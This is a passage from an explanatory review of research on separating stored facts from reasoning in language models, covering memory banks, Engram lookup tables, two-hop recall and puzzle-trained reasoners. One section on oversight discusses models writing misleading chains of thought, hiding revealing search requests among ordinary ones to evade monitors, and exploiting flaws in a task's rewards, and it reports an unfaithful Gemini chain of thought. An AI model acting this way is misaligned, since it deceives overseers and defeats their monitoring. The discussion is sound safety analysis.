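This design relies on the tendency of neural networks to forget and, unlike the database designs, does not hide facts from the anchor. If ordinary weights store a rare fact, later training on millions of unrelated pages can overwrite it. A block for a narrow subject changes only when the model trains on text about that subject, so a fact stored there is more likely to survive. On average, training updates a third-level block once for every 4,096 updates to the anchor.

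The benefit was largest for rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements mentioned least often in the training text, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time, and one with a memory bank was right 83% of the time. On seven broader tests of specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9% with the blocks chosen by subject and 51.3% with a general-purpose block of the same size, so it could reach most of its score without the bank.

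The bank matters much more for some facts. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in the anchor's reasoning to future work, but one of their results suggests that moving facts out of the anchor may help with other tasks. They used six tests that depend on common knowledge, such as answering questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. A 410-million-parameter anchor trained alongside a memory bank averaged 55.5% with only the general-purpose block, while an ordinary model trained on the same 2.2 trillion tokens averaged 53.2%. The researchers think storing rare facts in the bank left the anchor freer to learn common knowledge.

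They call this result preliminary, and it has at least two other possible explanations. The general-purpose block gave the anchor about 50 million extra parameters. They also trained the anchor on half of the tokens before adding the bank for the second half, but trained the ordinary model from scratch in a single run. In a smaller experiment, where both models had banks, adding the bank halfway through training gave a score 1.3 points higher than including it from the start. Part of the 2.3-point gain may therefore come from the training schedule.

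### A lookup table for short phrases

Other designs put the store inside the network's layers. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a layer containing many learned vectors, each with a key. The model compares its current vector with the keys and uses only the vectors whose keys match best. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes a version that has several million vectors and replaces a feed-forward layer.

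With these memory layers, the model must do some computation before it can form a query. Engram, introduced in January 2026 by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the text itself as the key. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It converts each sequence into row numbers in a table of learned vectors using a fixed formula, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows.

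The model then decides how much of the retrieved information to use. It computes a gate

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where h is its current vector, k is a vector calculated from the table's entry, d is their length, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved content by α before adding it to its own vector. A phrase can mean different things in different places, and two phrases can share a row by accident. If the retrieved content doesn't fit the context, the gate can move towards 0 and suppress it.

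Cheng and colleagues use the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" to explain why a lookup table might help. Earlier research found that a language model took six layers to identify her. The vector at "Wales" represented a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana in the sixth. With a table, the model can retrieve the meaning of "Princess of Wales" in one step. Since each lookup uses at most three tokens, the model still needs its other layers to connect the title to Diana.

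The researchers compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Engram had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. A larger version had 39.5 billion parameters, including a table of 18.5 billion. Scores are percentages.

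| Test | What it mainly requires | No table | Engram, 27 billion | Engram, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge and reasoning | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC, harder set | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
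| GSM8K | School word problems | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The 27-billion-parameter Engram, which uses a lookup table, gained 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, but about 2 on TriviaQA and almost nothing on PopQA, which both test factual recall. This is surprising, because one would expect a lookup table to help most with recall.

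Even so, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. When they switched it off in the finished model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt.

That conclusion may go too far. The table's keys are short phrases, including many names, so switching the table off could stop the model from recognising who or what a question is about. The facts might still be stored in the experts, but the model could no longer retrieve them. Factual scores would collapse whether the facts were in the table or in the experts. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because a model can often find an answer in a passage without knowing anything about the people in it.

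This experiment also can't show whether reasoning survives without the table. The model was always trained with it, and Cheng and colleagues warn that removing it afterwards makes the results noisy, especially on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore focus on factual recall and reading comprehension.

### Why might the table improve reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table in effect makes the network deeper. An ordinary model spends its early layers piecing together familiar names and phrases. A model that can look them up has more layers left for reasoning.

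Three findings suggest that Engram's tables save work that the early layers would otherwise do. When the vectors at each layer were converted into predictions, those from Engram's early layers were closer to its final answer than the ordinary model's were to its own. The vectors at Engram's fifth layer were most similar to those at about the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. In a smaller model, a single table worked best at the second layer and helped less the later it was placed.

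The researchers compared the fifth and twelfth layers only at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should give the largest head start. The comparison doesn't show that the model is seven layers ahead when it works through an equation, or that it uses any spare layers to reason.

The table may also help for reasons that have little to do with facts. The gate opens strongly for stock phrases such as "by the way" as well as for names. The largest gain on any test was 7.5 points on CCPM, where the model picks the line of classical Chinese poetry that matches a modern description. Handling fixed expressions with little computation could free the model's capacity for other work, even if most of its facts stayed in the experts. In that case, Engram's gains would be weak evidence about the effect of moving facts out.

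Engram also has fewer experts than the ordinary model, 55 instead of 72. Each token still goes to six of them, so each expert gets about 30% more training. This might account for some of the improvement in reasoning. It can't account for all of the table's benefit, because adding a table to a smaller model without removing any experts also improved its predictions, although that model then had more parameters in total.

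Tests on long prompts provide some evidence that the table frees capacity. Cheng and colleagues took a version of Engram from before the end of training, when it predicted text no better than the finished ordinary model, and gave both the same further training on long documents. Engram then scored 87.2% on a test of following a variable through a long text, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary model. On a test of finding several items at once, Engram scored 97.0% and the ordinary model 84.2%. The researchers think that the table handles local phrases and leaves attention free to connect distant parts of the text. A model that gets its facts from the prompt would need this ability, even if it isn't the same as reasoning about them.

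Engram's results are evidence against the idea that reasoning and recall must use the same weights in the same way. Merullo and colleagues' edit slightly lowered an already trained model's average score on BIG-Bench Hard. Engram, which stored some of its patterns separately from the start of training, scored higher on that benchmark than the ordinary model.

### What stays in the main weights

All of these designs leave general knowledge in the main weights. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, Zhao and colleagues store the date, the place and his mother's name in the database. The model keeps the general knowledge that he was born to a mother at some time and place. It must also be able to form the right query and use the result. Apple's anchor model also keeps common facts, because it is trained on every document.

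There also seems to be a limit to the share of weights that can usefully go into a store. Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of parameters that a model leaves idle for any given token and varied how they were split between experts and the table. The model predicted text best with about 20 to 25% of them in the table. With 60% in the table, it did about as well as with no table, and beyond that it did worse. They conclude that memory can't replace computation. The experiment doesn't measure how much of a model is memory, because the experts hold facts as well as skills, so it doesn't test Karpathy's view that most of what large models do is memory work.

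None of these experiments used a model of frontier size. The database models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Apple's largest anchor model had 1.4 billion. Engram's 40-billion-parameter version is still far smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. The Engram scores also come from models that had only been pretrained. The 27-billion-parameter version solved 30.7% of the MATH problems, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ma and Hewitt tested solved 64.9%. Reinforcement learning might preserve the table's advantage, or it might let the ordinary model catch up.

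Later work in 2026 extends the idea. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) presents a memory trained on a large body of text separately from the main model, so that developers could replace it or reuse it with other models. Huang's *TF-Engram* (2026) proposes a version of Engram that needs no training and keeps its table on a solid-state drive.

*HRM-Text* (2026) describes the model closest to a pure reasoner, a compact one that passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. It was trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, and few of its sources were chosen for their facts, yet it did well on GSM8K and MATH. The paper suggests joining such a model to an external or learned store like Engram's, but leaves that to future work.

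## What does a model lose when it must look facts up?

Karpathy doesn't want his cognitive core to look everything up. He told Patel that a model that did so would be searching all the time, and "then you can't think in your head". He didn't say how much of this thinking models do when the facts are in their weights.

Suppose someone asks a model for a week of spinach recipes for their father and mentions that he takes warfarin. Spinach is rich in vitamin K, which could make the drug less effective. A model with both facts in its weights might connect them at once. A model without them would have to search first, and it may not know to look up "warfarin and diet" because the person asked only about cooking. How much a model loses in each of these ways depends on how well other models use the facts they have stored.

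### Combining facts without writing them down

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and he married Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its steps can write "John Lennon" and then use the name to recall his wife. In latent reasoning, it has to produce "Yoko Ono" without first writing "John Lennon". Some layers must get from the song to Lennon, and later layers from Lennon to Ono. If the model had stored the marriage only in its early layers, it would reach Lennon too late to use that fact.

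A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can guess the answer without knowing the year. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text.

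In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the couples, the training data included this combined question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

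All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the new combined questions when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen, the two models for which the researchers could check this, assigned the right city no higher probability than one taken from another couple.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't explain the failure. If that order were random, it would be right about half the time, and the model would answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the facts in the right order, with the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces higher up, and Llama still did little better than chance.

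In other conditions, the models could combine two facts without writing out any steps. They did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. They also did so when one fact was real and the other invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked what year her favourite language was released. Llama answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have been if it had combined the facts perfectly.

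Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" as the answer to one question and as the subject of another, and that the vector it uses to produce the name doesn't work for looking up more facts. They admit that this doesn't explain why "Scala" works better than "Hay". The reason may be that "Scala" appears in thousands of contexts in the model's training data and "Hay" in only a few.

An experiment by Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, fits this explanation. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and trained models the size of GPT-2 on their biographies. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added pretraining text that combined two facts in this way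 for some of the people. With the best mixture of text formats, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about those people, but only 1% about everyone else. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% for both groups.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. For instance, a model could have stored the birthday of Zinedine's friend as one more fact about Zinedine. The models had at most 774 million parameters, so larger ones might learn something more general. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between silent and written answers to real-world questions narrows as models grow. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has genuine two-hop circuits, which work alongside shortcuts.

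These results suggest that models silently combine facts mainly when the facts concern things that appear often and in many connections. Karpathy would keep many such things in his basic curriculum. A model that doesn't store the birthplace of an obscure person's wife loses little ability to reason silently, because it probably couldn't have used that fact that way.

### Using a single stored fact

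Even one fact can be hard for a model to use without writing it down. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies like those they used to measure storage. They trained models on everyone's biography and on example questions about some of the people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the rest.

The models could give everyone's month of birth, but even after 25,000 examples they couldn't determine whether someone was born in an even-numbered month unless they wrote the month first. When they had to compare two people on something with 100 possible ranks, such as the standing of their universities, they did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples. Some could give a full date of birth but struggled to give only the year. Training the models to write out the steps didn't improve their answers when they left the steps out.

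Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, using up to 4,779 celebrities with Wikipedia pages and asking for an immediate answer.

| Question | Correct answers from GPT-4 | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| When was this person born? | 99% | Near 0% |
| Was this person born in an even-numbered month? | 50.7% | 50% |
| Which of two people was born earlier? (both born 1900–1910) | 52.3% | 50% |
| Which of two people was born earlier? (both born 1900–1950) | 71.1% | 50% |
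| Which of two people was born earlier? (any pair) | 81.6% | 50% |
| Who was born on this date, in this city, with this occupation? | 42% | Near 0% |

GPT-4 could state almost every date, and it could use the dates correctly once it had written them out. But when it had to answer immediately, it seems to have relied on only a rough estimate of when each person lived. That was enough to put a Victorian before a film star but not to order two people born in the same decade. Dean values knowing the length of the Golden Gate Bridge because it gives him a similarly rough sense of scale. A model may need memorised facts to make such estimates, but it doesn't need exact figures, which it can look up.

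In the last row, GPT-4 often couldn't identify a person from facts that it could recite when given the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models almost always failed such reversed questions unless the training text had also stated the facts in reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't serve as databases, which is one of Altman's reasons for wanting to keep facts elsewhere.

These GPT-4 results are now old. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still failed on examples of this kind in October 2024, and that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 later failed on the same examples. These are individual failures, not measured failure rates, and newer models may do better.

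### Are facts in the prompt easier to use?

GPT-4 could say whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing the sum, so its trouble with birth months didn't come from failing to understand "even". It could apply the idea silently to numbers in the prompt, but not to a date in its weights. Balesni and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama, which combined facts from the prompt but not facts it had learned from separate documents. A model might therefore do this kind of thinking better if it looks a fact up, even when the fact is already in its weights.

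A model that looks facts up must still have learned to combine what it reads. Allen-Zhu later trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and gave them a simple two-hop problem. The prompt stated three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of the other models reliably beat guessing.

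Unlike the Llama model that Balesni and colleagues tested, these models had no training in following instructions or reasoning after pretraining. Llama 3 had also trained on far more text. The comparison suggests that models can learn to reason silently over supplied facts, but that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach this quickly. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in pretraining. The case for doing so is even stronger for a pure reasoner, which would get nearly all its facts from the prompt.

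Putting each fact in the prompt takes time, however. A two-hop question may need two searches, one after the other, because the model can't search for Lennon's wife until it has identified Lennon. A model with both facts in its weights still has to write down "John Lennon", but it doesn't have to wait for a search engine or read several pages for each step. Calderon and colleagues similarly call stored knowledge essential for fluency, speed and integration, though they didn't test this.

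### Knowing what to search for

Some questions don't mention the facts needed to answer them. Allen-Zhu and Li give two examples from an existing test, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and "Would a pear sink in water?" To answer the first question using a search engine, a model has to identify dates as relevant, then look up when Aristotle died and when laptops appeared. For the second, it has to have learned that density determines whether something floats.

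In both cases, a model can use general knowledge to work out what to look up, and the missing detail is easy to find. For example, it can work out that it needs the density of pears without having memorised the figure. The spinach recipes are harder, because no general principle leads from spinach to warfarin. But a model could routinely check any medicine for interactions with food, as a careful pharmacist does. This routine is procedural knowledge, and it covers thousands of drugs without requiring the model to memorise a fact about any of them.

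A model that can't tell which details matter has to check more of them, and most of its searches will find nothing useful. If it has memorised even a vague link between warfarin and diet, it can go straight to the right page.

Stored facts help models find the right pages, as Gu and colleagues' tests with real and invented names showed. They might also help a model choose among search results. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on reversed questions about facts it had stored, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 produced the right answer 74% of the time, but picked it from four options 91% of the time. So a model that can't produce "Oasis" from memory may still recognise it as the answer on a page of results, whereas a pure reasoner would have to judge the page by its text alone.

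On the other hand, looking facts up avoids the difficulty that stored knowledge has with reversed questions. A search for "first gig" and "Boardwalk club" can find the page about Oasis whether or not the page mentions the band first.

### How one fact brings up another

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that language models, much like people, can recall a fact because something else reminded them of it, even when the question seems to need no reasoning. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B because a user can turn the chain of thought on or off in each. The models answered 2,000 closed-book questions, half from a corrected selection of SimpleQA and half from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right.

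Chains of thought helped all three models on both sets of questions, in some cases nearly doubling the share that a model got right at least once. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions need only one step, so the gains didn't come mainly from breaking problems into parts. Chains of thought didn't clearly help more on the questions marked as complex, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

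Part of the benefit of chain of thought came from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy was still higher than with no chain of thought, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less. Lengthening the filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

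The content of the chains of thought also helped. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with the chain of thought turned off. The model then recalled more answers than it did with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts worked as well as the full chain of thought and was much shorter.

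In one example, the researchers asked Gemini for the tenth king of Nepal. Answering immediately, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With its chain of thought on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list without the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when they gave it filler of the same length. In *Thinking to recall*, a later account for general readers, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) compare the list to a warm-up that makes the tenth name easier to retrieve.

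Listing the kings in order does more than remind the model, though, because it also removes some of the counting. Once the ninth king is listed, the model only has to recall who came next, which is a different and probably easier question than who was tenth.

It is also unclear how much these cues add when a model answers only once. Gekhman and colleagues report elsewhere that ordinary chains of thought reached 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with those for filler, repeating "Let me think." provided about three-quarters of the gain on SimpleQA and more than four-fifths on EntityQuestions. The researchers' claim that related facts account for most of the benefit applies when a model answers many times, and the cues bring up answers it would otherwise almost never give.

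False facts in a chain of thought can lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini's chains of thought. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers compared chains of thought for the same question.

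A model that looks facts up could get its cues from documents instead of from memory. One search for the kings of Nepal returns all ten, and the model is less likely to make one up. But the model gets only the cues that the page includes. If a page about warfarin mentions vitamin K but not spinach, the model has to know that spinach contains vitamin K, or search again.

Each of these experiments starts with a direct question, so none tests whether a model notices something relevant that nobody has asked about. They do show that written facts can lead a model to recall other facts it has stored. A pure reasoner would have fewer stored facts, so it would probably lose most in this kind of recall.

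### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A large model doesn't get the full benefit of its stored facts either, because it can't always recall them. Using WikiProfile, their test that separates facts a model hasn't stored from stored facts it can't recall, Calderon and colleagues found the largest problems with obscure subjects. GPT-5 had stored 91% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 98% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without a chain of thought, it could recall only 53% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 78% of the popular ones. With a chain of thought, these figures rose to 79% and 94%.

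Thinking does little to help a model produce a fact it never stored. In models trained for reasoning, chains of thought recovered at most about 20% of such facts, a much smaller share than for facts the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Some correct answers are expected, because a model can sometimes guess a fact or work it out from others, and the test may miss some facts the model has stored.

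The balance between the two problems changes with model size. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, the size Karpathy has in mind for his core, had not stored 85% of the facts and could reliably answer questions about fewer than 2%. The 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23%, but it had stored another 32% that it couldn't recall even with a chain of thought. A search engine could supply most of what the small model is missing. It could also help the large model with facts that take up space in its weights but are of little use to it there.

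This weakens the case for storing long-tail facts in bulk. Models are least able to recall these facts directly. A model often has to write out steps to reach them, and could have written a search query in that time. The case for storing common facts is stronger, since models recall them more easily and seem better able to combine them without writing out steps. Recall of both kinds could improve somewhat, because Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning models don't use their best methods of recall by default. Asking the models to think step by step helped them recall facts, though they needed no such instruction for mathematics or code.

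### Would lookups leave a readable record?

Some advocates of a pure reasoner hope that its requests for facts would give overseers a record that is hard to fake, because the model can't do its task without requesting the facts it needs. A chain of thought is easier to fake, since a model can write a misleading one and still do the task.

Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly because of the hope that a model would have to write out any complicated harmful plan, where a monitor could catch it. A model that can't combine even two facts silently should have to do this. Their first experiment seemed to support the hope, but the later ones showed that models can combine facts silently in some conditions.

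One of those conditions is that the facts are in the prompt, which is where a lookup puts them. Moving facts from the weights to the prompt could therefore make silent reasoning easier, and the model might write down less of its reasoning. An overseer would see which facts the model requested but not necessarily what it concluded from them.

A model's lookup requests can be ambiguous. A search for foods that interfere with warfarin looks the same whether the model will use the results to protect a patient or harm one. A model could also hide a revealing request among many ordinary ones, or use facts that were put in the prompt for another reason. Balesni and colleagues point out that the reasoning most relevant to safety often concerns things already in the context, such as a flaw in how a task rewards the model. The model could exploit such a flaw without looking anything up.

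The record also shows only the facts the model gets from outside. A core with a basic curriculum could reason from its common knowledge without making a request, and Zhao and colleagues' models kept more facts in their weights than intended. A model's chain of thought may not show how it found an answer either. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples, Gemini was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Its chain of thought restated the question and planned a web search, although it had no search tool. Gemini gave the correct year, 2018, both after this chain of thought and after meaningless filler.

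Balesni and colleagues suggest testing oversight by having a model attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors its chain of thought. The same test could show whether a record of the first model's lookups helps the monitor catch anything it would otherwise miss.

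## Can a model learn to reason from data that contain no facts about the world?

Nearly all the models described so far learned to reason from text that also contained facts about the world. Even VibeThinker-3B started from a base model trained on ordinary text. A more direct test of the pure reasoner would be to train a model from the start on data without such facts, then supply the facts in the prompt and measure how well it reasons about them.

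### Reasoning first, knowledge later

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose first training a new model on artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, and rewarding it for correct answers. Engineers would then keep its middle layers, replace the input and output layers with ones that handle words, and train it on language. The model's knowledge would be in an external memory, which it would learn to read from and write to while processing only a short stretch of text at a time.

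Han and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining encourages shortcuts. The text "2 × 5 = 10" gives the result of a calculation but not the working, so a model can learn to predict the "10" by memorising it or by picking up an accidental pattern in the nearby text. The text "2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10" also shows a method, but most writing on the internet leaves the working out. Training with rewards can teach the missing steps, because the model tries out intermediate steps and training strengthens those that lead to correct answers. Developers already do this after pretraining, but Han and colleagues suspect that this is too late, because the model has already learned ways of predicting text that further training can adjust but not replace.

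Han and colleagues draw on a precedent from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved through reward. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random play, never saw a human game, and became stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaZero differed in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. Their reward-only program won every game against a program that imitated expert players. It also played programs that had imitated experts first and then trained by reward, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. It won 66% of games against those trained with a mild penalty and 92% against those trained with a stronger one.

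These results suggest that much of the harm comes from the penalty rather than from the imitation. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of program could eventually play equally well. But they argue that developers of language models can't just drop the penalty, because a model trained without it tends to start producing gibberish that still earns reward.

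Go is also unusually easy to learn from reward alone. A program that plays random legal moves against itself will win some games and can learn from those wins, but a program that writes random words will almost never answer a question correctly. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers. The proposal starts with artificial tasks because they can use a much smaller vocabulary, and with ten symbols there are only 10¹⁰ possible answers of that length.

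Han and colleagues say that training a language model from scratch this way remains very challenging, so they instead took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had pretrained and gave it multiple-choice questions about which vector is at right angles to another. (Two vectors are at right angles if multiplying their matching entries and adding the products gives zero.) The model scored 89% on test questions before any further training. Training with reward alone raised this to 93%. When the researchers first trained it on questions paired with answers without any working, and then used reward, it scored 100% on the training questions but 80% on the test. It had learned to answer at once, so it no longer wrote out the steps that reward could have improved.

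This is decent evidence against training a model on bare answers before training it with reward. It is much weaker evidence on whether internet text does the same damage, because the most successful version had also been trained on internet text. That version already had most of its skill at the task before the experiment began.

Han and colleagues' other evidence comes from two obscure programming languages. They gave six models the full rules of each language, with worked examples, and asked for very simple programs. In one language, which has only eight commands, OpenAI's o1 averaged 59% across the tests and the other five models averaged 3%. None could reliably write a program to sort five items. They conclude that the models' knowledge of algorithms was tied to familiar languages such as Python. But o1 also went through ordinary pretraining before it was trained with reward, so its lead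 supports using reward but not starting with it. These models are also old, and Corrêa and colleagues' scrambled planning problems showed that newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can cope well with unfamiliar symbols.

### Models that have only seen puzzles

A Sudoku grid contains no facts about the world, and several very small networks have learned to solve hard puzzles without training on any text. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient introduced the first of these in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), a network with 27 million parameters that they trained on about 1,000 examples. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and two layers.

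The Tiny Recursive Model holds the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of working notes, all as vectors. It updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the draft. It runs this cycle up to three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Because it uses the same two layers throughout, it can do a long computation with few weights.

Both models also attempt ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require no language or specialised facts and assume only what children grasp before about the age of four, such as what counts as an object and how to count small numbers. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format.

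The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports them.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
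| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

So a network can learn to satisfy constraints and find paths with no world knowledge in its training data, and with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that some kinds of reasoning need neither facts nor many parameters.

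But the small models have an advantage in this comparison. The language models must solve each puzzle when they first see it in a prompt. The small models train on the before-and-after examples of the same puzzles they will face, in up to 1,000 variations made by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. This isn't cheating, because they never see the final answers during training, but it makes the task quite different.

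In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then retrained it using only the examples from the 400 public test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles meant to teach general skills. Its score on the public test puzzles fell from 41% to 31%, so about three-quarters of its performance came from practising on those puzzles rather than from what it had learned elsewhere.

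The model also receives each puzzle as an identification number and a starting grid, without the before-and-after examples. During training it has to learn which change belongs to which number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't trained on. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model uses a similar label for each ARC puzzle. ARC Prize describes this as writing a small program for each puzzle into the weights. CompressARC, an even smaller network with 76,000 parameters, starts afresh on every puzzle. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, according to Chollet and colleagues.

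The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's special architecture also contributes less than its name suggests. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original. Revising the draft answer mattered far more. Training with eight rounds of revision instead of one doubled the score. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the model often settles on the first stable answer it reaches, whether or not that answer is right.

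None of these networks is a general reasoner. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that does best at Sudoku solves no mazes, even after training on them. A pure reasoner must be able to work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem from the facts it is given, but these networks need another round of training.

Large language models, which have memorised many facts, have since far surpassed them and are now the best solvers of puzzles that require no facts. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5% of ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on a newer set of interactive puzzles, under the foundation's standard test conditions.

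This doesn't show that the facts help, because these models are also vastly larger and developers have trained them heavily by reward. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI systems, unlike people, reason well only in areas their training data cover. They thought that even success on ARC-AGI partly reflected such coverage. They also wrote that the field still needs new ideas, including a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

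### Abstract data before ordinary text

In another group of experiments, researchers train a language model first on abstract data and then on ordinary text. An early example is LIME (2021), in which Yuhuai Wu and colleagues trained models to substitute symbols in artificial expressions before training them on mathematical proofs.

Nested brackets are a simple kind of abstract data that contains no facts about the world. After "( [ { } ]", the only bracket that can close is ")". To predict it, a model has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order, however long ago they opened. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer models on data like this, then trained them to find one item among 30 labelled ones, a skill that models depend on when they get their facts from the prompt. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 98%.

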